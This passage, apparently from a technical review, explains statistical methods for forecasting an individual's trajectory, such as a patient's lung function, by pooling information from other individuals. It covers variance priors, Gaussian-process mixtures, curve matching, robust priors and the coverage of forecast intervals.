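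The problem gets worse when the model estimates level and slope together. The estimate can then be degenerate, with either a zero variance or a perfect correlation between level and slope. A perfect correlation would mean that a patient's level determines their slope exactly. Chung and colleagues simulated groups of ten observations in which levels and slopes varied independently. With five groups, maximum likelihood gave a degenerate estimate in 87% of samples when the standard deviation between groups was a quarter of the noise, and in 72% when the two were equal. REML did somewhat better, but still gave a degenerate estimate in over a third of samples with ten groups.

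### Priors on the variances

One remedy keeps the speed of maximum likelihood but adds a penalty that rules out an estimate of zero. *Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2012) multiplies the likelihood by a prior for the between-individual standard deviation. The prior is zero at zero, so the estimate is always positive, and it rises linearly from there, so small values remain possible. The default is to multiply the likelihood by the standard deviation. When maximum likelihood gives zero, the new estimate is about one standard error above zero. Lognormal and inverse-gamma priors also exclude zero, but they practically exclude small values too, even when the data support them.

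*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) recommends starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation, s, for full Bayes. With fewer than about five groups, this prior leaves too much probability on very large values, so the paper suggests a half-Cauchy prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(s² + c²). The density is fairly flat up to the scale c, which the analyst sets somewhat above the value expected for s, and then falls off slowly. Because it is highest at zero, an analyst who looks only for the most probable value of s can still get an estimate of zero. Full Bayes avoids this by averaging over the whole posterior distribution.

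Gelman compared priors using data on coaching programmes for a school admissions test. With eight schools, the uniform prior gave sensible results. With only three, it allowed implausibly large differences between schools, and a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of these. He also tested the inverse-gamma prior, long a standard choice because it is convenient to compute with. Analysts set its two parameters to a small number such as 0.001 and call it noninformative. In the eight-school data, however, it pushed the estimated variation between schools strongly towards zero, and the result depended on which small number he chose. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), a later simulation study, found less bias in most settings with half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals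 with similar coverage.

For the five slopes above, the methods give these weights on the patient's own slope:

| Method | Weight |
|---|---|
| REML | 0 |
| Likelihood times the standard deviation | 0.37 |
| The same, with a prior that peaks at 1 point a year | 0.11 |
| Full Bayes, uniform prior | 0.32 |
| Full Bayes, half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 2 | 0.20 |
| Best weight, if the true variance is 1 | 0.17 |

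The default penalty and the uniform prior give similar weights. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that the default approximates the posterior median under a noninformative prior. Both weights are too high here. A weight of 0.37 gives an expected squared error of 1.07, slightly worse than complete pooling. If the true variance were 4, however, the same weight would give an error of 2.3, compared with 4 for complete pooling. The default penalty therefore limits the error when patients differ greatly. The two priors that use a rough estimate of how much slopes vary come closer to the best weight. With so few patients, a clinic would do better to take that estimate from a large registry than to rely on any default.

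### Common or separate settings

The modeler also has to decide whether all individuals share one noise variance and one covariance function. Some patients' readings probably scatter more than others', but a patient's variance is hard to estimate from a short record. A variance estimated from nine independent readings, the median number per patient in the British registry, has a standard error of 50% of the true value. With four readings, the standard error is 82%.

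Leroy and colleagues compared the two options on data in which each individual really had a different amplitude, length-scale and noise variance:

| | Separate settings | Common settings |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast MSE, same observation times | 19.9 | 21.7 |
| Forecast MSE, different observation times | 14.5 | 18.1 |
| Coverage of the mean curve's 95% intervals, same times | 71% | 91% |
| Coverage of the mean curve's 95% intervals, different times | 81% | 93% |

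Separate settings had lower forecast errors, as expected when they match the data. But with 100 datasets, the standard errors of these averages are between 2 and 5.5, so the advantage could be due to chance. The loss of coverage is much clearer. With so many parameters, the algorithm sometimes produces a nearly singular covariance matrix for one individual. That individual then appears extremely precise and dominates the mean curve, making the curve look more certain than it is. Separate settings also took about three times as long to train. Every individual in this test had 30 readings, so the case for common settings should be stronger in most clinical data.

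The analyst can also partially pool the variances. Duan and colleagues do this for the standard deviation of each patient's fluctuations, giving it a half-Cauchy prior with a shared scale that the model learns from all patients. A patient with few readings therefore gets an estimate close to the typical value, while a patient with a long and unusually variable record can get a larger one.

### Likelihood and hidden futures

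The likelihood of a record is the probability of the first reading, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. With quarterly visits, maximising the likelihood therefore means choosing the settings that best forecast the next quarter. These settings are also good for a five-year forecast if the model is right, but they may not be if it is wrong, because a model can describe changes between visits well and still treat temporary differences as permanent, or the reverse.

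The alternative is to choose the settings that best forecast observations hidden from the model. If the analyst hides readings at random, however, this tests interpolation, because most hidden readings have visible neighbours on both sides. In the earlier autoregressive example, the standard error is 4.7 points for a missing quarter whose neighbours are both known exactly, but 9.9 points for a forecast two years after the last visit. A random test would therefore make the model look about twice as accurate as it is for the forecasts the clinic needs.

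Choosing a model by how well it fills gaps can also favour the worse long-range forecaster. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, the individual process alone had a quarter of the mean curve's error when filling gaps, but twice its error in long-range forecasts.

A test for forecasting should therefore hide the last part of each record:

1. Set some individuals aside completely for a final check.
2. For the others, choose a forecast origin that leaves a hidden period as long as the horizon of interest.
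3. Hide everything after the origin, including treatments and events that the clinic wouldn't have known about.
4. Estimate the population curve, the variances and the memory again from the remaining data.
5. Forecast the hidden readings and record the errors separately for each horizon, next to those of the population curve alone and the individual's record alone.
6. Repeat this for each candidate model, choose one, and test it once on the individuals set aside in step 1.

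Leroy and colleagues used part of this scheme for French swimmers. They set aside 692 of 1,731 women and 3,150 of 7,876 men, and forecast the last 20% of each swimmer's results from the first 80%. Hiding a percentage is simple, but it combines forecasts over different lengths of time. The men had 12 results on average, so usually only two or three races were hidden. Hiding a fixed period, such as the last two years, would show more clearly how accurate the forecasts are over that length of time.

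Hidden futures are scarce, so forecasters can settle only a limited number of questions with them. Duan and colleagues' test had about 200 hidden lung scores, but they came from only 19 patients, and a patient who does worse than expected tends to do so at several visits in a row. It is sensible to estimate the many variances by likelihood and use hidden futures for a few larger choices, such as whether deviations fade or persist, and to calibrate how strongly to pool towards a chosen group of similar individuals.

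### Learning how similar two electricity series are

Launay, Philippe and Lamarche (2018), in *Construction of an informative hierarchical prior for a small sample*, use the data to set how much to borrow between just two series. They forecast French electricity demand with a model that has separate coefficients for the seasons, the type of day and the effect of cold weather. The model normally needs several years of data, but they fitted it to a year or less from the population of interest. They also had records from 2004 to 2010 for a related population.

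They could have used the long series' estimates directly as the prior for the short one. But these estimates are so precise that a few months of new data could hardly change them, even if the populations differed. Launay and colleagues therefore multiply each coefficient θⱼ from the long series by a similarity parameter kⱼ:

prior mean of θⱼ = kⱼ × (estimate from the long series)

kⱼ ~ Normal(q, 1/r)

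A kⱼ of 1 means that the two populations have the same coefficient, and a kⱼ of 0.5 means that the short series' coefficient is half the other's. The average similarity q has a vague prior centred on 1, and r describes how consistent the similarity is across coefficients. Another parameter loosens or tightens the whole prior. Two series are normally far too few to estimate a between-individual variance, but this model can estimate one because it compares many coefficients of the same two series.

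As expected, the similarity parameters were close to 1 for a population that covered almost the same customers as the long series. For a population with about half the total demand, the parameters for the average level of demand were close to 0.5.

Launay and colleagues then shortened the record from twelve months to six, always ending in December 2010, and forecast the first half of 2011. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of demand:

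| Months of data | Fit to past data, vague prior | Fit to past data, informed prior | Forecast, vague prior | Forecast, informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.82 | 3.18 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 1.49 | 1.52 | 16.72 | 3.26 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 224.40 | 3.62 |

With the vague prior, the model that fit past data most closely made by far the worst forecasts. Its data covered only July to December, so nothing constrained its seasonal coefficients for January to June. The informed prior supplied information about those months, but it made almost no difference when the model had twelve months of data.

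In another test, the informed prior had an error of 3.1% over 30 days in July 2010, compared with 5.8% for the best of four alternatives. This result is less convincing because the long series ran to the end of July 2010, so it included the month being forecast, for nearly the same customers. The 2011 test doesn't have this problem.

Neither test compares learning the similarity with copying the long series' coefficients, so the tests show that borrowing helps, but not whether learning how much to borrow helps further. A simulation with count data partly addresses this. Fixing the prior at the long sample's estimates worked best when the two populations were identical, but did worse than a vague prior when they differed. The prior with learned similarity performed well in both cases.

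## Choosing which other individuals to learn from

The electricity forecasters had one related series to learn from, but a clinic has hundreds of other patients, and some are much more useful than others for predicting a given patient's future.

### Exchangeability

Hierarchical models assume that individuals are exchangeable, which means that before seeing the data, the forecaster knows nothing that sets any of them apart. Formally, the joint probability distribution of their true curves stays the same if the individuals swap labels. Exchangeable patients can still differ greatly, as long as the forecaster can't tell in advance who will do well. The review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) warns that the performance of hierarchical models depends on this assumption.

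The exchangeability assumption fails when the forecaster knows something relevant that distinguishes some individuals from others. A patient who is about to start ivacaftor is not exchangeable with untreated patients, and the pitchers in Brown's baseball data were not exchangeable with the other batters.

A single mean curve can also describe patients badly when they differ in ways nobody can see in advance. Suppose half of all patients are stable and the other half lose 4 points a year, but no one knows which patients are which. The patients are exchangeable, yet the mean curve falls by 2 points a year, which matches no patient, and after five years it is off by 10 points for everyone.

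A patient's own record corrects part of this error. The true slopes have a variance of 4. With five yearly readings and a noise variance of 50, a patient's fitted slope has an error variance of 5, so its weight in the estimate is 4/(4 + 5), or 0.44. For a patient whose fitted slope is −4, the estimated true slope is −2.9. A forecaster who knows that only the slopes 0 and −4 occur would put the probability that this patient is in the declining group at 83% and estimate the slope at −3.3.

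| Expected squared error in the slope | Five yearly readings | Ten yearly readings |
|---|---|---|
| One mean curve, normally distributed slopes | 2.22 | 0.53 |
| Two known courses, unknown membership | 2.07 | 0.06 |

With five readings, knowing the two courses reduces the error by only 7%, because it is still unclear which course the patient is on. With ten readings, it reduces the error by almost 90%. Real groups overlap more than these two, so the gain for them would be smaller.

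### Covariates that shift the mean curve

The simplest way to handle known differences is to let the mean curve depend on covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as sex, treatment or year of birth. Exchangeability then has to hold only among individuals with the same characteristics. Shi and colleagues do this by regressing on height, weight and sex.

Covariates are also the only information about a patient who has no readings yet, but they may not help much. Schulam and Saria's forecasts from covariates alone were off by 12 to 13 points.

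Each extra covariate also leaves fewer people to estimate each mean curve. In the earlier example, the forecast variance for a new patient was 157.5 with 20 training patients and 180 with five. Splitting the 20 into four groups of five therefore improves forecasts only if differences between the groups account for more than about an eighth of the variance. Partial pooling can limit this loss of precision by shrinking each group's curve towards the overall curve, as it does for individuals.

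### Subtypes that nobody has labelled

In many diseases, doctors don't know which characteristics separate the typical courses. Schulam and Saria let the data define the groups. Their model for patient i is

yᵢ(t) = p(xᵢ) + s_z(t) + bᵢ₀ + bᵢ₁t + fᵢ(t) + εᵢ(t)

- The population layer p(xᵢ) moves the whole curve up or down according to sex, race and two antibodies.
- The subtype layer s_z(t) is a B-spline curve shared by everyone of subtype z. The number of subtypes was nine, chosen with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.
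- The individual layer bᵢ₀ + bᵢ₁t is a lasting difference in level and slope, caused for example by smoking.
- The structured noise fᵢ(t) covers temporary changes, such as those from an infection. It is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a standard deviation of 6 points, and its correlation falls to 37% after two years.
- The remaining noise εᵢ(t) has a standard deviation of 1 point.

Schulam and Saria set the standard deviations of the individual layer to 4 points for the level and 0.1 points a year for the slope. The slope term therefore changes a typical patient's forecast by only about a point over ten years. Almost all long-term differences in decline have to come from the subtypes, so assigning a patient to the wrong subtype can cause a large error in the long-term forecast.

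Before the first reading, each subtype g has a probability π_g(xᵢ) that depends on the covariates. After the readings yᵢ arrive, the probability becomes proportional to

π_g(xᵢ) × N(yᵢ | mean curve of subtype g, K)

The second factor is the normal density of the readings around that subtype's curve, with a covariance matrix K that combines the individual layer, the temporary changes and the noise.

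For example, suppose a patient has a 30% probability of belonging to a subtype that loses 6 points a year and a 70% probability of belonging to a stable one. Both subtypes start at the same level, the patient's first reading is at that level, and the second is exactly on the declining curve. With Schulam and Saria's variances, the probability of the declining subtype rises to 46% if the second reading comes after one year, 75% after two years and over 99% after four. The probability rises with the gap because a 6-point drop could easily be temporary, but a 24-point drop is very unlikely to be.

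One of the real patients was a 50-year-old woman with an antibody linked to active lung disease. After a year, the model gave a stable course a probability of 57%. After a sudden dip in the second year, it moved 21% of the probability to a rapidly declining course. Another patient, a 60-year-old man, started with low lung function and later recovered. The full model identified the recovering subtype after one year, because the individual layer could shift that subtype's curve down to his level. Without that layer, the model gave recovery a low probability until after the second year.

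The table compares the full model with a Gaussian process that has the same covariates but no subtypes, and with a version that has subtypes but no individual layer.

| MAE, in points, by period of follow-up | Years 1–2 | Years 2–4 | Years 4–8 | Years 8–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One year of readings** | | | | |
| No subtypes | 5.49 | 7.70 | 9.67 | 10.71 |
| Subtypes, no individual layer | 6.17 | 7.12 | 9.38 | 12.85 |
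| Full model | 5.26 | 7.04 | 10.17 | 12.12 |
| **Four years of readings** | | | | |
| No subtypes | | | 6.00 | 8.88 |
| Subtypes, no individual layer | | | 5.75 | 9.16 |
| Full model | | | 5.14 | 7.58 |

With four years of readings, the full model's error is about 14% lower than that of the model without subtypes, and with two years it is 5 to 8% lower. With only one year, the full model is better up to year four and worse afterwards. Its error beyond year eight is 12.12 points, almost the same as the 12.14 points for the model that used no readings.

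The problem probably arises partly because Schulam and Saria forecast from only the most likely subtype, which they say clinicians find easier to interpret. In the earlier example with slopes of 0 and −4, suppose a patient has a 57% probability of being stable. Forecasting a slope of 0 gives an expected squared error of 6.9, while forecasting the probability-weighted average of −1.7 gives 3.9. Averaging over the subtypes would therefore probably have improved the early long-range forecasts.

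Subtypes also helped identify the patients who were getting worse fastest. About 7.5% of patients declined by more than 10 points, making them candidates for aggressive treatment. The full model predicted 31% of these declines, compared with 17% for the model without subtypes. Schulam and Saria give false-positive rates of 81% and 90%, respectively. If these are the shares of warnings that were wrong, as seems likely, even the full model would give about four false warnings for every correct one.

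### Mixtures of Gaussian processes

Shi and Wang extended the two-stage Gaussian process method to several groups in 2008. Leroy, Latouche and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-Specific Predictions with Multi-Task Gaussian Processes*, did the same for the one-stage method Magma. Their version, MagmaClust, gives each group k its own mean curve and estimates the curves and everyone's group membership together. The forecast for a new individual is

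Σ τₖ N(μₖ, Γₖ)

where τₖ is the probability that the individual belongs to group k, and μₖ and Γₖ are the mean and covariance of the forecast within that group. If two groups are about equally likely, the forecast has two peaks, and its average may lie between them at a value that is unlikely to occur. A clinic should then see both possible courses and their probabilities.

In an illustration with three simulated groups, MagmaClust forecast a new individual more accurately than Magma, which uses a single mean curve, and with narrower intervals. But the advantage can be small on other data. *Product Kernel Interpolation for Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2018) compares a similar cluster model with a standard Gaussian process for many related series, which also shares information across individuals. The cluster model clearly outperformed a model that treated all the data as a single series,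 but was only slightly better than the standard one. Adding explicit groups may help little if a model already represents how individuals' curves are related.

Covariates and the shape of a person's record can both help assign people to groups. *Predictions Based on the Clustering of Heterogeneous Functions* (2015) uses both to forecast players' careers. For a player with no record, the forecast depends on the groups that the covariates suggest. For an active player, the method fills in the missing years using retired players whose careers had a similar shape.

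The forecaster also has to choose the number of groups. Leroy and colleagues simulated 50 datasets for each true number of groups and selected the number with a criterion that penalises complexity:

| True number of groups | Correct with 50 individuals | Correct with 100 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 96% |
| 3 | 74% | 84% |
| 4 | 58% | 80% |
| 5 | 52% | 68% |

When the method got the number of groups wrong, it usually found too few, and it never split a single group in two. However, the simulated data followed the model's assumptions. Suppose instead that patients' rates of decline vary continuously, with many slow decliners and a long tail of fast ones. Two normal distributions fit this pattern better than one, so with enough patients the criterion will select two groups. The forecasts may still be good, but the clinic would be wrong to conclude that there are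 two kinds of disease.

Leaving out the individual layer can also create misleading groups. If patients differ permanently in level and the model has no other way to represent this, it will sort them into high and low groups instead of stable and declining ones. Schulam and Saria found that a plain mixture model failed to recover the typical courses for this reason, so they had to use the full model's subtypes in their version without an individual layer.

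### Matching similar records

Matching avoids defining groups. *Curve Matching* (van Buuren, 2014) proposed forecasting a child's growth by searching existing databases for children with similar records. *Curve matching to predict growth in patients receiving growth hormone therapy* (van Dommelen, Arnaud and Koledova, 2022) tested the idea on children with growth disorders, using a database of 3,213 smoothed growth curves. For each child, the method selected the 25 curves closest to the child's measurements so far and averaged how those children grew afterwards, giving more weight to common growth patterns.

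Heights are in standard deviations from the average for the child's age and sex. With only the height at the start of treatment, the forecast error after one year had a standard deviation of 0.3 units. One more measurement in the first three months reduced this to 0.2, or about 1.3 cm at age 11. After two years, the standard deviation of the error was 0.4 with measurements from the first three months, 0.3 with the first six months and 0.2 with the first twelve.

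Early matches can be wrong for the same reason that early subtype assignments can. One child's height score hardly changed in the first six months, so the method matched the child with others who grew slowly. The child then grew rapidly, and the forecast was much too low until new measurements led to different matches.

These figures probably understate the error. Both the database and the test excluded children whose height score did not rise over the years of treatment, about a tenth of those otherwise eligible. A clinic can't apply this filter to a new patient because it depends on the child's future growth.

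Smoothing the database can also remove the forecast's shrinkage toward the population mean, which matters more when readings are noisy. In the earlier example with a population mean of 70, patients with a single raw reading of 60 have true levels that average 63.3, so averaging their later scores shrinks the forecast by the right amount. If the clinic instead matches the reading of 60 to smoothed curves that pass through 60, it gets a forecast near 60, as if the reading contained no noise. Height measurements are precise enough that this matters little.

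Restricting the matches to children with the same diagnosis left the errors almost the same or slightly larger, probably because the two diagnoses in the data had very similar average growth curves. Medically important characteristics can be useless for choosing which individuals to pool.

### Final levels and remaining change

A forecast can use either the final level of matched individuals or their change after the matched stage. Suppose a patient scores 60 today, and similar patients averaged 70 at the same stage and 62 five years later. Using their final level gives a five-year forecast of 62, while using their change of −8 gives 52. The forecast of 62 is right if the patient's 10-point disadvantage disappears by then, and 52 is right if it remains.

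*Target-Constrained Pooling for Trajectory Extrapolation* (Wang, Cardie and Galhotra, 2026) uses both signals. Suppose the target (the individual to forecast) has last observed value b and true final value V, and the curve of another individual, source k, lies βₖ above the target's. Then the source's value is b + βₖ + noise at the matched stage and V + βₖ + noise at the end.

- Averaging the sources' final values leaves the average of βₖ as an error. If the target itself is unusual, more sources do not remove this error.
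- Adding the sources' later changes to b cancels βₖ, but includes the noise of two readings instead of one. It also relies on finding the right stage to match.

The method starts with a forecast from any existing model and makes two adjusted versions, one for each estimate of V. The full adjustment grows steadily over the forecast period so that the forecast ends at the estimate, and a strength between 0 and 1 sets how much of this adjustment to apply. Wang, Cardie and Galhotra choose the strength separately for each signal by hiding the later part of other curves and finding the value that best forecasts the hidden parts. They then average the two adjusted forecasts, using a weight that limits how often and how badly the method makes a forecast worse without giving up average accuracy.

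Tests of the method covered 25,245 targets in five datasets. Three datasets record how cells respond to increasing drug doses, and two record how machine-learning models perform as training or data increases. None follows people over time. The method received the first 70% of each target and forecast the rest, running both forwards and backwards along the curve.

The method reduced the mean RMSE by 35.8% to 42.1% compared with ten forecasters that used only the target's own data, and it lowered the mean RMSE in every dataset and direction. Combining final levels with later changes gave an error 2.7% to 4.5% lower than using final levels alone and 1.7% to 2.4% lower than using later changes alone.

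Most of this advantage comes from pooling at all. On a sample of 1,032 targets, Wang, Cardie and Galhotra also let the original forecasters use the other curves. One of these was LKGP, a Gaussian process that models many curves together:

| Data available to LKGP | RMSE of LKGP | RMSE after adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.303 | 0.191 | 37.2% |
| Target and selected sources | 0.190 | 0.178 | 6.5% |
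| Target and all permitted sources | 0.176 | 0.173 | 1.65% |

With all the sources, LKGP's error before any adjustment was lower than every target-only forecaster's error after adjustment. The eight simpler forecasters pooled less effectively because they shared only one fitted shape across curves. The adjustment still reduced their errors by 28% to 36%.

Errors fell by 14.5% to 24.4% when the final values came from other cohorts, such as cells treated with a different drug. Using the target's own cohort reduced errors by a further 14.7% to 17.5% of the original error. Within a cohort, using about 20 representative curves instead of all 257 available on average raised the error by at most about 1%.

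The method also made the forecast worse for 4,900 to 7,321 targets, or 19% to 29%, depending on the original forecaster. Calibrating the strength of the adjustment, instead of always applying it in full, reduced the total increase in error among such targets by 34% to 40% and hardly changed average accuracy. The assumption that every curve moves in a known direction also did harm. It was wrong for 5,202 targets, whose errors were 2.1% to 5.7% lower without it. A clinic that assumed lung function can only decline would make the same mistake with patients who improve on a new drug.

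### Priors that give way to the record

A forecaster can also keep the whole population and reduce its influence when it conflicts with the individual's record. This approach comes mainly from clinical trials, where statisticians want to use earlier trials without letting them overwhelm new data. A robust mixture prior combines an informative part, estimated from the other data, with a vague part that allows almost any value:

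prior = (1 − ε) × informative part + ε × vague part

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets an ε of 0.2 as a 20% chance that the earlier data conflict with the new data. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the updated weight of the vague part as

ε f_V / (ε f_V + (1 − ε) f_I)

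where f_V and f_I are the probability densities of the new data under the vague and informative parts. When the new data are far from what the informative part predicts, f_I becomes tiny and the vague part takes over.

The same calculation works for one patient's slope. Suppose slopes in the population have a mean of −2 and a variance of 1, and the slope estimated from the patient's five yearly readings has a sampling variance of 5. The vague part has the same mean but a variance of 25, and ε is 0.2.

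| Patient's fitted slope | Updated weight of the vague part | Estimate with the robust prior | Estimate with the ordinary prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10% | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| −5 | 17% | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| −8 | 55% | −5.2 | −3.0 |
| −10 | 89% | −8.1 | −3.3 |

With the robust prior, the estimate barely changes for a moderate deviation but mostly follows the patient's record when the deviation is extreme. Like the heavy-tailed priors discussed earlier, the robust prior reduces the over-shrinkage of very unusual individuals. *Modelling between- and within-season trajectories in elite athletic performance data* (2024) builds heavy tails into a model of swimmers' performance that also allows an individual's level to change abruptly.

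Making the vague part wider does not make the prior more cautious, because a very wide distribution gives a low density to every value, even extreme ones. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns that this puts a high weight back on the informative part. In the example, for a fitted slope of −8, raising the vague variance from 25 to 2,500 lowers the vague part's updated weight from 55% to 20% and moves the estimate from −5.2 to −4.0. The degree of doubt expressed by an ε of 0.2 therefore depends on the vague variance, and *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) argues that analysts should choose the two together.

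*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes another version, which chooses the smallest ε that removes any statistically significant conflict between the prior and the data. This version would leave the ordinary prior unchanged for the patient with a fitted slope of −5, because the gap of 3 points a year is only 1.2 times the standard deviation that the prior predicts for fitted slopes.

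A short record therefore limits this method too. If a patient's true slope is −5, five yearly readings are usually too few to show that the population is a poor guide. With ten yearly readings and the same fitted slope, the vague part's weight rises to 46% and the estimate becomes −4.4. But the ordinary prior would then give −3.9, because it also gives more weight to a longer record.

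## Forecast intervals for one individual

Most of the forecasts so far have been single numbers. A clinic also needs to know how much the actual reading could differ from the forecast, and that depends on several sources of error.

### The parts of the forecast variance

Suppose, as before, that deviations have a variance of 100 across patients and a correlation of 0.8 per quarter, and that the noise in each reading has a variance of 50. The clinic has one reading from the patient, and it has estimated the mean curve from 20 other patients with readings at every age. The variance of the next reading around its forecast has four parts:

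| Part of the variance | Next quarter | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise in the future reading | 50 | 50 |
| Uncertainty about the present deviation | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Future drift of the deviation | 36 | 100 |
| Uncertainty about the mean curve | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Total | 112.7 | 157.5 |
| 95% interval | ±20.8 points | ±24.6 points |

After one reading, the individual's present deviation still has a variance of 33.3. The deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size by the next quarter, so this uncertainty contributes 0.8² × 33.3 = 21.3 to the forecast variance. Drift adds 100 × (1 − 0.8²) = 36, replacing the variation that has faded.

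Measurement noise is the largest source of uncertainty in a forecast for the next quarter, and drift is the largest after five years. By then, the total uncertainty is the same as for a patient with no readings.

More readings would narrow the interval only slightly. Even an unlimited number of earlier quarterly readings would reduce the variance of the present deviation only from 33.3 to 25.6, because old readings reflect deviations that have since faded. The interval for the next quarter would narrow from ±20.8 to ±20.3. The interval for the patient's underlying curve, without measurement noise, would be ±15.5.

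If patients instead have permanent slopes, there is no drift, but error in the estimated slope adds more uncertainty at longer horizons. With five yearly readings and the earlier variances, it adds 21 to the variance of the forecast change after five years and 83 after ten.

### Estimated means and variances

The table treats the variances as known, so it leaves out a fifth source of error, which is the error in estimating them. To see how much this can matter, suppose the clinic uses the five patients with levels of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 to calculate a 95% interval for a sixth patient's level, and that levels are normally distributed. The last two columns give the average coverage over many samples of five or 20 patients.

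| Method | Interval for the sixth patient | Coverage, 5 patients | Coverage, 20 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimated mean as exact throughout | 70 ± 13.9 | 82% | 92% |
| Use the unbiased variance | 70 ± 15.5 | 85% | 93% |
| Also add the uncertainty of the mean | 70 ± 17.0 | 88% | 94% |
| Also allow for uncertainty about the variance | 70 ± 24.0 | 95% | 95% |

The last row uses a multiplier of 2.78, from Student's t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96. With five patients, uncertainty about the variance matters more than the two errors connected with the mean. With 20 patients, all three are small. Full Bayes makes a similar correction, but empirical Bayes methods such as Magma don't.

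Uncertainty about the mean curve matters most at ages that few patients have reached. In the earlier example with only two readings at some age, Magma's forecast variance for a new patient was 223, including 73 from uncertainty about the mean curve. This gives a 95% interval of ±29.3 points. Ignoring uncertainty about the curve narrows the interval to ±24.0 points, which covers about 89% of outcomes.

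### Coverage in Magma's tests

In the simulation that compared forecast errors, Leroy and colleagues also counted how many of the ten hidden readings fell inside the 95% intervals. Coverage averaged 93.8% for Magma, 90.4% for the two-stage method and 74.0% for a Gaussian process fitted to the individual alone. Over 100 datasets, these averages have standard errors of about 1.4, 1.8 and 3.3 points. Magma's coverage is therefore compatible with 95%, while the two-stage method's is probably too low. Coverage for the individual-only process is clearly too low, partly because its prior mean is zero.

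Coverage was similar on the records of French swimmers. Magma's coverage was 95.3% for women and 93.9% for men, compared with 72.7% and 78.2% for the individual-only process.

Coverage fell when Leroy and colleagues simulated individuals with different variances and length-scales and gave each one separate settings:

| Coverage of 95% forecast intervals | Same observation times | Different observation times |
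|---|---|---|
| Similar individuals, common settings | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Differing individuals, separate settings | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Differing individuals, common settings | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The last row suggests that separate settings are not the only cause. Common settings did no better on these data when observation times were the same. They did 3.4 points better when the times differed, but each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The earlier results for the mean curve's intervals are much stronger evidence against separate settings.

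Magma's coverage also varied a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points. The standard deviation would have been about 8 points if the intervals had missed each of the ten hidden readings independently. The misses cluster because a forecast that is wrong for an individual at one time is usually wrong at neighbouring times too.

### The limit set by the individual's own record

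A larger registry reduces the error in the mean curve and the variances. Ogden proves that, in her model with estimated deviation shapes, the estimate of one person's curve at any given time approaches the estimate a forecaster would make from the same readings if they knew the true population mean and covariance, as the number of individuals grows. This holds even if each person has only a few readings. The proof assumes that the model is correct, including the number of shapes, and it applies only to times within the range that the population's data cover.

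Each dataset in her simulations had 50 to 500 individuals with two, three, five or ten readings each. In one set of simulations, every curve was a stretched and shifted copy of the same wavy line. With five or more readings per person, the error was already close to the limit with 50 individuals. After that, only more readings from the individual could reduce it. The pattern was similar in simulated growth curves that the model could only approximate.

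Not every method reached the limit. With ten readings per person, some versions of functional principal component analysis were less accurate than fitting each person separately. A large population removes the extra error from estimating the shared structure only if the method estimates that structure well.

Ogden's 95% intervals for the underlying curve had close to the stated coverage. Because they are intervals for the curve, and she averaged their coverage over individuals and over times interspersed with the readings, the result is little evidence about forecasts beyond the last visit. In her model, enough readings determine a person's whole curve. But if deviations drift, as in the quarterly example, most of the uncertainty about a reading five years ahead remains even when the past is measured perfectly.

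### Coverage on average and for each individual

An interval method can have 95% coverage over a population and still fail the same people almost every time. In the example with five yearly readings, true slopes have a mean of −2 and a variance of 1, and the partially pooled estimate has a 95% interval of ±1.8 points a year. The coverage for patients with a given true slope is:

| True slope, points a year | Coverage with partial pooling | Coverage with no pooling |
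|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | 95% |
| −3 | 99.5% | 95% |
| −4 | 63% | 95% |
| −5 | 3% | 95% |

With partial pooling, average coverage over all patients is exactly 95%, but about 90% of the misses occur among the 13% of patients whose slopes differ from the mean by more than 1.5 points a year, including those declining fastest. The unpooled interval has the same coverage for every patient, but at ±4.4 points it is too wide to distinguish rapid decline from improvement.

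Like the estimates, the partially pooled interval is still correct for patients grouped by their fitted slope. If the model is right, 95% of patients with a fitted slope of −5 have a true slope inside their interval.

Differences in noise between patients have a similar effect. Suppose single readings vary around a patient's level with a standard deviation of 4 points in half of all patients and 8 in the other half, and the clinic uses the combined value of 6.3 for everyone. Even if the clinic knows each patient's level exactly, its 95% intervals cover 99.8% of the next readings for the steadier patients and 88% for the others. Average coverage is 94%, so checking only the average would miss the problem.

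### Intervals without a model of the errors

All these intervals rely on assumptions about normality, variances and memory. Conformal prediction instead sets the width from the errors a forecasting method makes. In the simplest form, split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits any model to some individuals, forecasts others whose outcomes are known, and sorts the errors by size. With 99 errors, a 90% interval is the new forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest. If the new individual is exchangeable with the other 99, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is no larger than that value with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the model is wrong, though a bad model makes the intervals wide.

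The argument fails if the forecaster treats every reading as a separate case, because readings from one patient resemble one another. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) proposes several remedies for forecasting a new individual. One is to draw a single reading at random from each person, which restores exchangeability but discards most of the data. Repeating the draw many times and combining the results reduces this loss. Another method averages the error distributions of different people, so that everyone counts equally. With data from 18 drivers limited to three hours of sleep a night, 90% intervals from repeated draws covered 95% of reaction times, and those from averaged distributions covered 87%.

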